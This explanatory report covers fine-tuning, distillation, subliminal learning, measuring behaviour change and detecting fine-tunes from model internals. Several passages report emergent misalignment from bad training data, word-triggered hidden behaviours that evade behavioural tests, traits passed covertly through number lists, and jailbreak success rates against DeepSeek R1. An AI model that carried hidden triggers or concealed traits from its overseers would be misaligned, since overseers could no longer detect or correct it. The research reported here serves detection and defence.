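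Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Researchers already knew how to measure these faults, and unknown ones are harder. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, was less optimistic about Anthropic's own training in December, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

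### Countermeasures

Adding good examples to the fine-tuning data helps, but it may not restore the model's original behaviour. When Qi and colleagues added 500 examples of safe responses to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%. Using 1,000 safe examples didn't help further, as the rate was 22.1%. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the share of bad data mattered. Their tests detected mild misalignment when 75% of the code examples were insecure, or when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong. Smaller shares aren't necessarily safe, because these figures show only where the tests detected a problem.

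A company can also retrain a model after it has become misaligned. Training a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours didn't fully return to their original levels. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated good examples seem to stop the bad behaviour from spreading to other tasks without fully removing the original tendency to write insecure code.

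**Explaining the training context** worked very well in Betley and colleagues' third control experiment, where the user asked for insecure code. Researchers who add such explanations on purpose call the method inoculation prompting. The method suits a security firm that needs a model to produce flawed code for testing. It is less useful to a company that doesn't know which of its examples are bad, and a company that does know can often delete them.

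**Limiting the size of the update** has a less consistent effect. In Qi and colleagues' tests, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more, so gentler settings should help. But using a small adapter doesn't reliably prevent emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues cite work in which Turner and colleagues produced it with a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix. Stopping early doesn't reliably help either. The Qwen model learned to write insecure code before it became misaligned, but that ability was still improving as misalignment grew, so there was no clear point to stop. A more targeted option is to suppress, during training, the activations linked to misalignment. Betley and colleagues cite two studies in which this substantially reduced the problem, though it requires access to the model's internals.

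**Testing outside the target task** is the only way to find out whether the other measures have worked. An insurer that tunes a model on its letters should send it harmful requests to check that it still refuses them, and ask it open questions about unrelated subjects to check for malicious answers. It should repeat some of those questions in the format of the training examples, and sample many answers to each. Even these tests could miss a model that misbehaves only when a particular word appears in the user's message. Betley and colleagues showed that such models are possible.

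Inspecting a model's activations can reveal a problem before behavioural tests do. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment tests still showed 0%. But customers of a fine-tuning API can't see activations, so they would have to rely on the provider to run this check.

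## What does distillation carry from one model to another?

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's outputs. This can give the student new skills, and sometimes traits that nobody meant to pass on. Much of the bad advice and flawed code in the emergent misalignment experiments also came from another language model.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They treated a network's knowledge as the relation between its inputs and outputs, which a network of any size can try to imitate. If knowledge is instead identified with the network's weights, it's hard to see how to move it into a smaller network.

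A teacher model's outputs contain more than its top answer. A teacher that sorts photographs might give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot. These probabilities, called soft targets, show which mistakes are more reasonable, while an ordinary label records only that the picture shows a BMW.

A good teacher is often so confident that the small probabilities barely affect the student's loss. Hinton and colleagues solved this by adding a temperature T to the softmax formula:

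pᵢ = exp(vᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ / T)

Here vᵢ is the teacher's score for option i. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary probabilities, and a higher one evens them out. Suppose the teacher gives three options scores of 4, 2 and 0:

| Temperature | Option A (score 4) | Option B (score 2) | Option C (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

The order stays the same, but option C now has more than five times as much probability as before.

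The student trains at the same temperature. Its loss is −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, where qᵢ is the student's probability for option i, and the gradient for each of its scores is (qᵢ − pᵢ) / T. If the student starts with no preference, each qᵢ is one third, and at a temperature of 2 the gradients are −0.17 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.12 for C. Training moves each score against its gradient, so A's score rises, and C's falls nearly three times as far as B's. An ordinary label of "A" would push B and C down equally. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

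Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The smaller network made 74 errors when it also learned to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20.

They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test wrong, mainly because its bias towards the answer "3" was much too low. After the researchers raised that bias, it missed only 14. The student had never seen a 3 in training, but it had learned what one looks like from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits.

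For a language model, a soft target is a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. The simplest form of the method needs a teacher and student with the same vocabulary, and it needs the teacher's full probabilities, which usually means having its weights.

### Learning from text

A company that can only send requests to a teacher can still collect its answers and fine-tune a student on them. The loss is the same as in supervised fine-tuning, −log π(y|x), except that the answer y comes from the teacher. Each answer contains only the tokens the teacher produced, not their probabilities, but repeated answers approximate those probabilities. If the teacher in the example above answers the same request 1,000 times, it will produce A about 867 times, B about 117 times and C about 16 times. On average, training on all those answers pushes the student in the same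 direction as training on the soft targets at a temperature of 1, but it takes many more examples to convey the same information.

Companies rarely want the student to copy everything the teacher produces, so they usually filter the teacher's answers. They might keep only code that runs, or solutions with the right final number. The student can then learn from better answers than the teacher normally gives.

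This method trains the student only on text the teacher wrote, so when the student later makes a mistake, it has to continue from a position that never came up in training. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the answers while the teacher grades every token. The grade is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the token divided by the student's. Suppose the student gives A a probability of 50% and B 40%, while the teacher gives them 86.7% and 11.7%. If the student writes A, its grade is log(0.867 / 0.5), or 0.55. If it writes B, the grade is −1.23, and training makes B less likely. On-policy distillation is close to reinforcement learning, but with a grade for every token instead of one for the whole answer.

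In context distillation, the teacher and the student start as the same model, and only the teacher gets a prompt. If c is the prompt, x a request and θ₀ the original weights, training looks for new weights θ such that

P(y | x; θ) ≈ P(y | c, x; θ₀)

For example, an insurer might have a 3,000-token system prompt on how to write its letters. It runs the model with this prompt on several thousand customer questions, saves the answers, and trains the model on the questions and answers without the prompt. The tuned model should then write in the house style with no instructions, which makes each request 3,000 tokens shorter.

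Context distillation copies a prompt's effect only approximately, because that effect varies from token to token and one weight change has to reproduce it for all of them. The copy will probably work best for requests similar to those in training. Distillation also makes the instructions harder to revise, because the insurer can no longer change a rule by editing a sentence.

### DeepSeek's students

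In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion weights, and six much smaller students. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company made them. DeepSeek had a partly trained version of R1 write several solutions to each of a large set of problems, and kept only the correct ones. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read, which left about 600,000 examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 on subjects such as writing, translation and factual questions, some of them from the training data of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The full set had 804,745 examples, averaging 5,355 tokens each, and three quarters were about maths or code.

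Each student went through this set two or three times in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right on a single attempt. AIME is a maths competition, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

| Model | Starting point | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion weights | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
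| Student, 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 8 billion | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, 14 billion | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 32 billion | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 70 billion | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1, the teacher | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | – | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

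The smallest student solved three times as many competition problems as GPT-4o, but did much worse on the science questions. It had apparently learned how to work through a maths problem at length, which helps less when a question depends on knowing facts. The training data was also weighted towards maths, with only about 10,000 examples on science and related subjects. None of the students matched R1 on any of the three tests.

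DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It took Qwen2.5-32B, the same model it had used to make the 32-billion-parameter student, and trained it for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, code and science problems. That model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled student. It also scored lower on GPQA Diamond (55.0% against 62.1%) and LiveCodeBench (40.2% against 57.2%).

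This fits the evidence that reinforcement learning mostly builds on solutions a model can already find, whereas a student gets complete solutions from the start. In early experiments, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers got longer, the models tended to repeat themselves. A later run on a maths model with 7 billion weights worked but reached only 22.3%.

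Distillation looks cheap in this comparison because someone had already paid to train the teacher. DeepSeek put the cost of creating the training examples at about $10,000, out of $294,000 for all the training that turned its base model into R1. The total excludes the much larger cost of the base model. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

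By the end of 2026, these students are far behind the leading models. GPT-5 Mini, a small commercial model from 2025, solved 76% of the AIME 2025 problems in Agrawal and colleagues' tests, about as many as R1 itself. The students are still useful for comparing how models of different sizes reason, because their weights are public and they all learned from the same examples. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) used five of them for this purpose. Leading laboratories also regularly distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

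### A light fine-tune or a new model

Distillation is usually ranked as the deepest intervention because it produces a different model. Whether it belongs there depends on the student's starting point. Hinton and colleagues trained their small network from scratch in a single round, so it was a new model.

DeepSeek made its student models by giving existing models extra training. One pass through the examples is about 4.3 billion tokens, so three passes are about 13 billion. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, more than 450 times as many. By this measure, the students' fine-tuning was fairly large, but small compared with the training their starting models had already received. Whether the teacher's training should also count is a separate question that matters for EU law.

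In context distillation, the student is the company's current model, and a small LoRA adapter may be enough to store the change. This is ordinary fine-tuning with a different source of examples. "Distillation" therefore describes where the training signal comes from, and a company that reports only that it distilled a model has not revealed how much the training changed the model.

### Subliminal learning

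A teacher model can also pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt had no such effect.

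The trait generally passed on only when the teacher and student started from the same model. For instance, numbers from GPT-4.1 nano didn't change the preferences of a Qwen model. This suggests that the numbers contain small statistical irregularities that affect only a model with nearly the same weights, rather than a message about owls that any reader could decode.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has weights θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J measures how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. Multiplying this by the teacher's own change gives

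Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. The step therefore never moves the student against the direction in which the teacher moved, even if the inputs are lists of numbers and Δ came from training on owls. If the student started from different weights, its J would be different and the argument would fail. The owl teacher had a prompt instead of new weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to it exactly.

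Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, with 10,000 number sequences per animal. They found the effect for more animals than Cloud and colleagues had, but it depended heavily on the rank of the LoRA adapter. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect was weak or absent at very low or very high ranks, and it disappeared when they updated all the weights.

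The effect also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained one Qwen student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. With that prompt, 98% of the student's answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves, compared with 13% with no system prompt and under 1% with Qwen's usual prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%. In students trained with Qwen's usual prompt, the researchers got most of the effect by switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen". The preference apparently became tied to words that were always present during training.

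These results are consistent with the theorem, which covers one very small step and guarantees only the direction of the student's shift. That shift may be too small to notice, and thousands of further steps can take the student in a different direction. When a model can update all its weights, it may learn the pattern of digits directly without picking up the preference. Nief and colleagues also found no effect in Llama 3.1. However, Cloud and colleagues got strong and consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning API. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models, so Nief and colleagues' explanation may not apply to it.

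For a company, the risk is greatest when the student and teacher share a starting model, as they always do in context distillation. Reading the training data won't reveal the problem. Work by Schrodi and colleagues, described by Nief and colleagues, suggests a more promising check. Schrodi and colleagues located the few tokens where a teacher with the trait and a model without it would make different predictions. When training skipped those tokens, the student no longer picked up the trait.

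### What happens to safety behaviour

A student learns what its training data shows, and that data may contain little of the teacher's safety training. DeepSeek, for example, collected its students' reasoning examples before R1's last stage of training, which included reinforcement learning for harmlessness. It also gave the students no reinforcement learning of their own.

Some of a teacher's safety may come from outside the model. DeepSeek's own service checks conversations against a list of risky terms, and DeepSeek-V3 reviews the conversations that match. On 1,120 test questions, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time without this filter and 8.5% with it. When the researchers added jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get round a model's refusals, the rate was 85.9% without the filter and 4.3% with it. Distillation doesn't copy a filter that runs outside the teacher, so whoever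 deploys the student has to build another one, as DeepSeek advises. The paper gives no safety scores for the students, so it doesn't show how their safety compares with R1's.

Qi and colleagues' experiments give a more direct indication of what happens to refusals. The answers in their Alpaca dataset came from an OpenAI model, so fine-tuning on it was a simple form of distillation. It weakened refusals somewhat more than fine-tuning on Dolly, whose answers were written by people. In this test, the teacher's safety training did not protect the student's refusals, presumably because the everyday requests in the dataset rarely called for one. A student that starts as a base model has no safety training to lose, but such data won't teach it much about refusing either.

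A model can learn good conduct from text that displays it. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on ethical advice greatly reduced Claude Sonnet 4's misaligned actions only when Claude had rewritten the advice to fit its constitution. The emergent misalignment experiments showed that models can learn bad conduct from text too.

Anthropic argues that models built through unauthorised distillation are "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards, but it reports no test of this prediction. The prediction is plausible for refusals, since Anthropic says the companies that distilled Claude mostly asked it for help with coding, reasoning and tool use. But the student's developer can add its own safety training, so distillation doesn't inevitably produce a model without safeguards.

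A developer can use a teacher to give a student restrictions that the teacher doesn't have. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid such subjects. It also alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. If so, Claude's judgements would have shaped the student even if the student wasn't trained on any text Claude wrote.

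### Who may distil a model

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. Its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls distillation authorised when it takes place within one company or under a permissive licence for an open model. Distilling R1 meets the second condition because DeepSeek's licence lets anyone train other models on its outputs. Commercial providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are stricter, and their terms forbid customers from using outputs to develop competing models. An insurer that wants a small model to sort its own mail is unlikely to be a competitor, but it should still check how its provider's terms define one.

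Some providers sell distillation as a service but limit the choice of student model. In late 2024, Amazon Bedrock introduced a service that trains a smaller model from its catalogue on a larger model's answers. OpenAI launched similar tools that year for its own smaller models, but they depend on its fine-tuning service, which it is closing.

In 2026, American companies repeatedly accused Chinese ones of distilling their models without permission. OpenAI went first, claiming in a February memo to US lawmakers that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on the abilities of American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). On February 23, Anthropic accused three companies of sending Claude more than 16 million requests in total: over 13 million from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot AI and 150,000 from DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't offer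 Claude commercially in China, and it says the companies got access through fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the claims.

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation, telling US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the newspaper that distillation is a common way to compress models and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

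Moonshot faced two more accusations. In July, researchers objected to American claims that it had distilled a US model to build Kimi K3, citing a lack of evidence and Kimi K3's technical innovations, according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

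By then the US government had taken up the issue. On September 8, several agencies issued an advisory that named six Chinese companies, and some American legislation now mentions distillation by name. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the allegations had no factual or legal basis. Its spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Critics in the United States have made a similar charge of double standards. Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's complaint with the company's own agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over its training data.

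Anthropic agrees that distillation is "a widely used and legitimate training method". Its complaint is that these companies broke its terms and regional restrictions. Most of the evidence for that is in Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't check. It says it traced the requests through technical data, some of which matched particular researchers or senior staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

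It is harder still to tell how much the accused companies gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the published figures don't measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI. The number of exchanges is a poor guide. Researchers have substantially improved capable models with as few as 1,000 well-chosen examples, so even the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek could have made a large difference. But those exchanges could also have come from tests and discarded experiments that contributed nothing to a finished model.

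## Does a deeper method always change behaviour more?

Researchers can measure a change in a model's behaviour in several ways, and the measures don't always agree.

### Measuring a change in behaviour

KL divergence compares the probabilities that the original and adapted models give on the same request. If the original gives outcome i a probability of pᵢ and the adapted model gives it qᵢ, then

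KL(q‖p) = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The result is zero when the two models agree exactly. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

In this invented example, an insurer's model sorts claims into three groups: approve, refer to staff, or reject. The insurer tries a new system prompt that tells the model to give customers the benefit of the doubt. Separately, it tries a light fine-tune on a few hundred past decisions. The table shows the probability of each outcome for a typical claim.

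| Version | Approve | Refer | Reject | KL from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| New prompt | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.203 |
| Light fine-tune | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.0055 |

For the prompt, the sum is 0.80 × ln 1.6 + 0.15 × ln 0.5 + 0.05 × ln 0.25, or 0.376 − 0.104 − 0.069 = 0.203. The prompt changed no weights, yet by this measure it changed the model's behaviour about 37 times as much as the fine-tune did. With a higher learning rate or more one-sided examples, the fine-tune could have had a larger effect than the prompt.

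An average KL can hide a rare but serious change. Suppose a different fine-tune leaves the probabilities unchanged for 99% of claims. On the other 1%, perhaps claims from one postcode, it raises the probability of rejection to 98% and leaves 1% for each of the other outcomes. The divergence on those claims is 1.48 nats, but the average over all claims is only 0.015, less than a tenth of the prompt's. KL also doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. Computing it exactly requires both models' probabilities. An API may not provide them, so a customer may have to count outcomes over many claims instead.

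A second approach is to test the adapted model on unrelated tasks. In the forgetting experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in losses on other tasks in the small digit network and 71% in the language models. In the digit network, three measures of how much the weights changed accounted for only 34% to 58%. Some small weight changes caused forgetting even though some large ones caused none.

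KL can't replace tests on other tasks, though. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared KL with the drop in other abilities across several models, methods and datasets, and found that a larger KL did not always come with more forgetting. The correlation was only 0.52, so a straight-line relationship accounts for about 27% of the variation.

Three other properties matter to a company. **Persistence** is whether the change survives when the context changes. If the insurer deletes its new prompt, the next claim gets the original probabilities, but the fine-tune's small shift remains. Users may also try to override a change. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes a test of this on characters created by system prompts, activation steering, distillation alone, and a fuller training process. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise each character from ordinary answers, then checked whether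 the classifier still recognised it when users tried to make the model break the role.

**Reversibility** is how easily the company can remove the change, or just one unwanted part of it. **Detectability** is whether someone who was not told about the change can find it.

### Teaching a model new facts

The fairest comparisons give each method the same information. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) did this with Gemini 1.5 Flash. One of its datasets had 3,600 short descriptions of invented celebrities, such as a film director called Daphne Barrington. For the celebrities in the test, the training text always put the name before the description. The test gave the description, and the model had to pick the right name.

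With the whole dataset in its context, the model answered nearly every question correctly. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same text, it got almost none right. The original model, without the data, did about as well as chance, so fine-tuning had changed the answers a great deal but made them worse. The tuned model always chose names that had followed a description in training, which belonged to other celebrities.

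Lampinen and colleagues then gave a language model the training data in its context and had it write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences. Fine-tuning on this larger set raised accuracy to about the level of the in-context method. The weights could hold the reversed facts, but fine-tuning on the original text alone had not stored them in a usable form.

The gap was smaller on a richer dataset of invented animals and objects, where fine-tuning alone did somewhat better than chance on reversed facts. Neither method did well on categories for which the data gave only one fact. These experiments used one older model, and many of the words were nonsense, which may have made the tasks harder than they would be with a company's own documents.

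Retrieval does well in similar tests. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared retrieval from Wikipedia with continued pretraining on the same articles. It used 910 new multiple-choice questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. Two recent studies added supervised training on questions and answers to the comparison. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used events from 2024 and questions that combine several facts. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for one model from each study.

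| Events and model | No adaptation | Retrieval | Continued pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 87.5 | 50.4 | – |
| 2024, Mistral 7B | 27.6 | 65.4 | 32.0 | 81.3 |
| 2025, Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 91 | 9 | 80 |

Training on the articles helped very little in all three studies. In the 2023 test, adding ten paraphrases of each passage raised accuracy from 50.4% to 58.8%, still far below the accuracy with retrieval. Continued pretraining on the original passages lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 35.3% to 21.9%.

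Supervised fine-tuning beat retrieval on the 2024 events, but the comparison was uneven. The tuned model had an extra output layer trained to choose among four options, while the retrieval model had only three worked examples to show it the format. The training and test questions also came from the same articles, although different AI models wrote the two sets. On the 2025 disasters, retrieval had an advantage because the researchers always supplied the right article, which a real search would sometimes miss.

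*RING* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, August 2026) is a larger test that used about 170,000 news articles from June and July 2025. Without help, Qwen3 8B answered 6.8% of the English questions correctly. LoRA raised this to 21.4% and full fine-tuning to 26.9%. Retrieving a single article raised it to as much as 33.8%, and retrieving ten and keeping the best three raised it to 39.5%.

But Xu and colleagues also showed that weights can store facts more effectively than ordinary fine-tuning suggests. Their method adds a separate set of weights for the news and trains the model with reinforcement learning to recall a relevant passage before answering. It reached 35.1% on Qwen3 8B and 41.2% on the 14-billion-parameter version, compared with 38.3% for the best retrieval setup on the larger model, although retrieval stayed ahead in Chinese. It also began answering after 0.8 seconds instead of 4.9.

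The drawback is having to update the model as the news changes. When Xu and colleagues added articles in batches, full fine-tuning on only the newest batch reduced accuracy from about 27% to about 12% by the time the model had seen 100,000 articles. Their own method stayed above 30%, but it still needs more training for each update. They also warn that the model may distort a passage as it recalls it, which makes its answers harder to audit.

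### Teaching a model a task

Fine-tuning can have the larger effect when a task depends on judgement that is easier to show than to describe. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026), a study from IBM, examines when a chatbot should ask the user to clarify a question. If a chatbot has suggested two credit cards and the user asks about the rewards of "this credit card", it should ask which one. But if the user has already mentioned working in the Northeast division, a question about "this division" needs no clarification.

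The researchers trained LoRA adapters on 3,509 conversations and tested them on 383 others. They gave seven prompted models a single set of written rules. The table shows how often four of the systems correctly decided whether to ask.

| System | Ambiguous | Clear | Clear but looks ambiguous | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B with LoRA | 91.3% | 99.5% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| Granite 4.1 3B, prompted | 26.9% | 88.0% | 55.7% | 64.8% |
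| GPT-4o, prompted | 48.1% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 93.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% | 73.1% |

The adapter raised the same 3-billion-parameter model's score by almost 32 percentage points, and it outscored much larger models. GPT-5.6 Sol caught nearly all the ambiguous questions but asked for clarification too often, while GPT-4o asked too rarely. Because only 104 of the 383 test questions were ambiguous, a program that never asked would have scored 72.8%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

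This is strong evidence that a small fine-tune can outperform a plain prompt, but weaker evidence that prompting can't do the job. The training and test conversations came from the same process, so the adapter could learn how IBM's annotators judge borderline cases. The prompted models had to infer this from the rules, and He and colleagues used the same prompt for all of them instead of optimising one for each. Optimisation can matter a lot, since optimised prompts beat reinforcement learning on five of six tasks in Agrawal and colleagues' comparison. Still, another of IBM's adapters, for a similar small model, kept its lead on conversations about banking and telecoms, which were not in its training data.

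A 2026 study by Shenfeld and colleagues is one of the few to report KL for both a prompt and a fine-tune on the same task. Qwen2.5 7B had to choose the right software command for a request. It succeeded 42% of the time unaided and 100% with a worked solution in its context. The worked solution moved the model 0.68 nats from the original, while supervised fine-tuning on such solutions moved it 1.26 nats. Here the deeper method changed behaviour more, unlike in the invented insurance example. But each prompt included a solution to the same request the model was answering, which a company wouldn't have in normal use.

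Fine-tunes also differ in how far their effects spread. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), researchers trained models to adopt certain characters, including an unsafe one, and compared how often the character appeared on requests like those in training and on unrelated ones. Some runs updated only three neighbouring layers. In these runs, for a given effect on the training task, the unsafe character spread more when the updated layers were earlier in the model. All the runs changed weights, so knowing that a company fine-tuned a model isn't enough to predict how far the effects will spread.

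### Finding a fine-tune from inside the model

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave traces even when the model is processing something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 fine-tuned models built on seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts or how to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and others gave harmful advice. One had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning.

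The researchers ran each tuned model and its original on the first few words of 10,000 random web texts. If h is the original's activation at position j, and h′ is the tuned model's, they computed

δⱼ = average of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ)

over all the texts, using the middle layer and the first five tokens. The web texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so one might expect only noise. Instead, when the researchers translated δ into tokens, many were about the subject of the training data. For a model trained on false facts about baking, one of the top tokens was "Culinary". They also added δ to the tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. A model trained on risky financial advice then recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

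An AI agent based on GPT-5 used these clues to guess what each model had learned. With up to five test questions, it identified the general subject or purpose of 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Finding the details was harder. The first agent's descriptions got a high grade for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

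The traces seem to come from overfitting. Every training example shares a subject, so the model can lower its loss by always favouring that subject. When Minder and colleagues removed the activation difference, the models did worse on their training data, and two of the three they tested did better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened the traces, but some models then learned the intended facts less well. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded the mark for naming the general subject. Broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

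This method should therefore work best on a company's narrow, repetitive dataset, and less well on a varied one. It also requires the activations of both models. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) suggests that people who can see only a model's answers may still be able to identify the subject of its training data. In its tests on LoRA models, which included datasets the classifier had never seen, features of the outputs were about as useful as activations. But an earlier method, Delta Activations, had grouped models by subject much better from activations than from outputs, so it isn't settled whether outputs work as well.

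Other researchers look for traces in the weights. They subtract the original weights from the tuned ones, find the directions in which the model changed most, and flag inputs that activate those directions unusually strongly. This can catch a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), nobody had compared this approach with methods based on activations. Researchers had tested the weight-based approach on individual inputs that trigger a hidden behaviour, and the activation-based methods on whole models with no trigger.

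An investigator can't find a system prompt by inspecting a model's weights, because the prompt isn't stored there. They need the company's records of what it sent to the model. A user who sees only the answers may not be able to tell which method produced them, since a prompt, a fine-tune or a student model could each lead to the same 80% approval rate.

### When a company combines methods

Companies often use several methods at once, which makes it harder to tell what caused a change. Ovadia and colleagues tested fine-tuning and retrieval separately and together on the 2023 events. These are the results for Mistral 7B, with paraphrased passages in the training data:

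| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1% | 87.5% |
| Fine-tuned model | 58.8% | 83.0% |

Fine-tuning raised the score by 10.7 points without retrieval but lowered it by 4.5 points with retrieval. Its contribution therefore depends on whether the system already had retrieval. One compromise is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages a method's contribution over every order in which the company could add the methods. By this measure, fine-tuning contributed 3.1 points and retrieval 31.8 points of the total gain of 34.9. But this average would mislead a company that already has retrieval, because fine-tuning made the system with retrieval worse.

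Conversely, different changes can lead to the same improvement. In a retrieval system, a company can fine-tune the embedding model, the language model or both. *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025), a study from the bank Capital One, found that several ways of tuning the two models, together or separately, improved answers about equally. If a company tunes both and the answers improve, the final score won't show which change was responsible.

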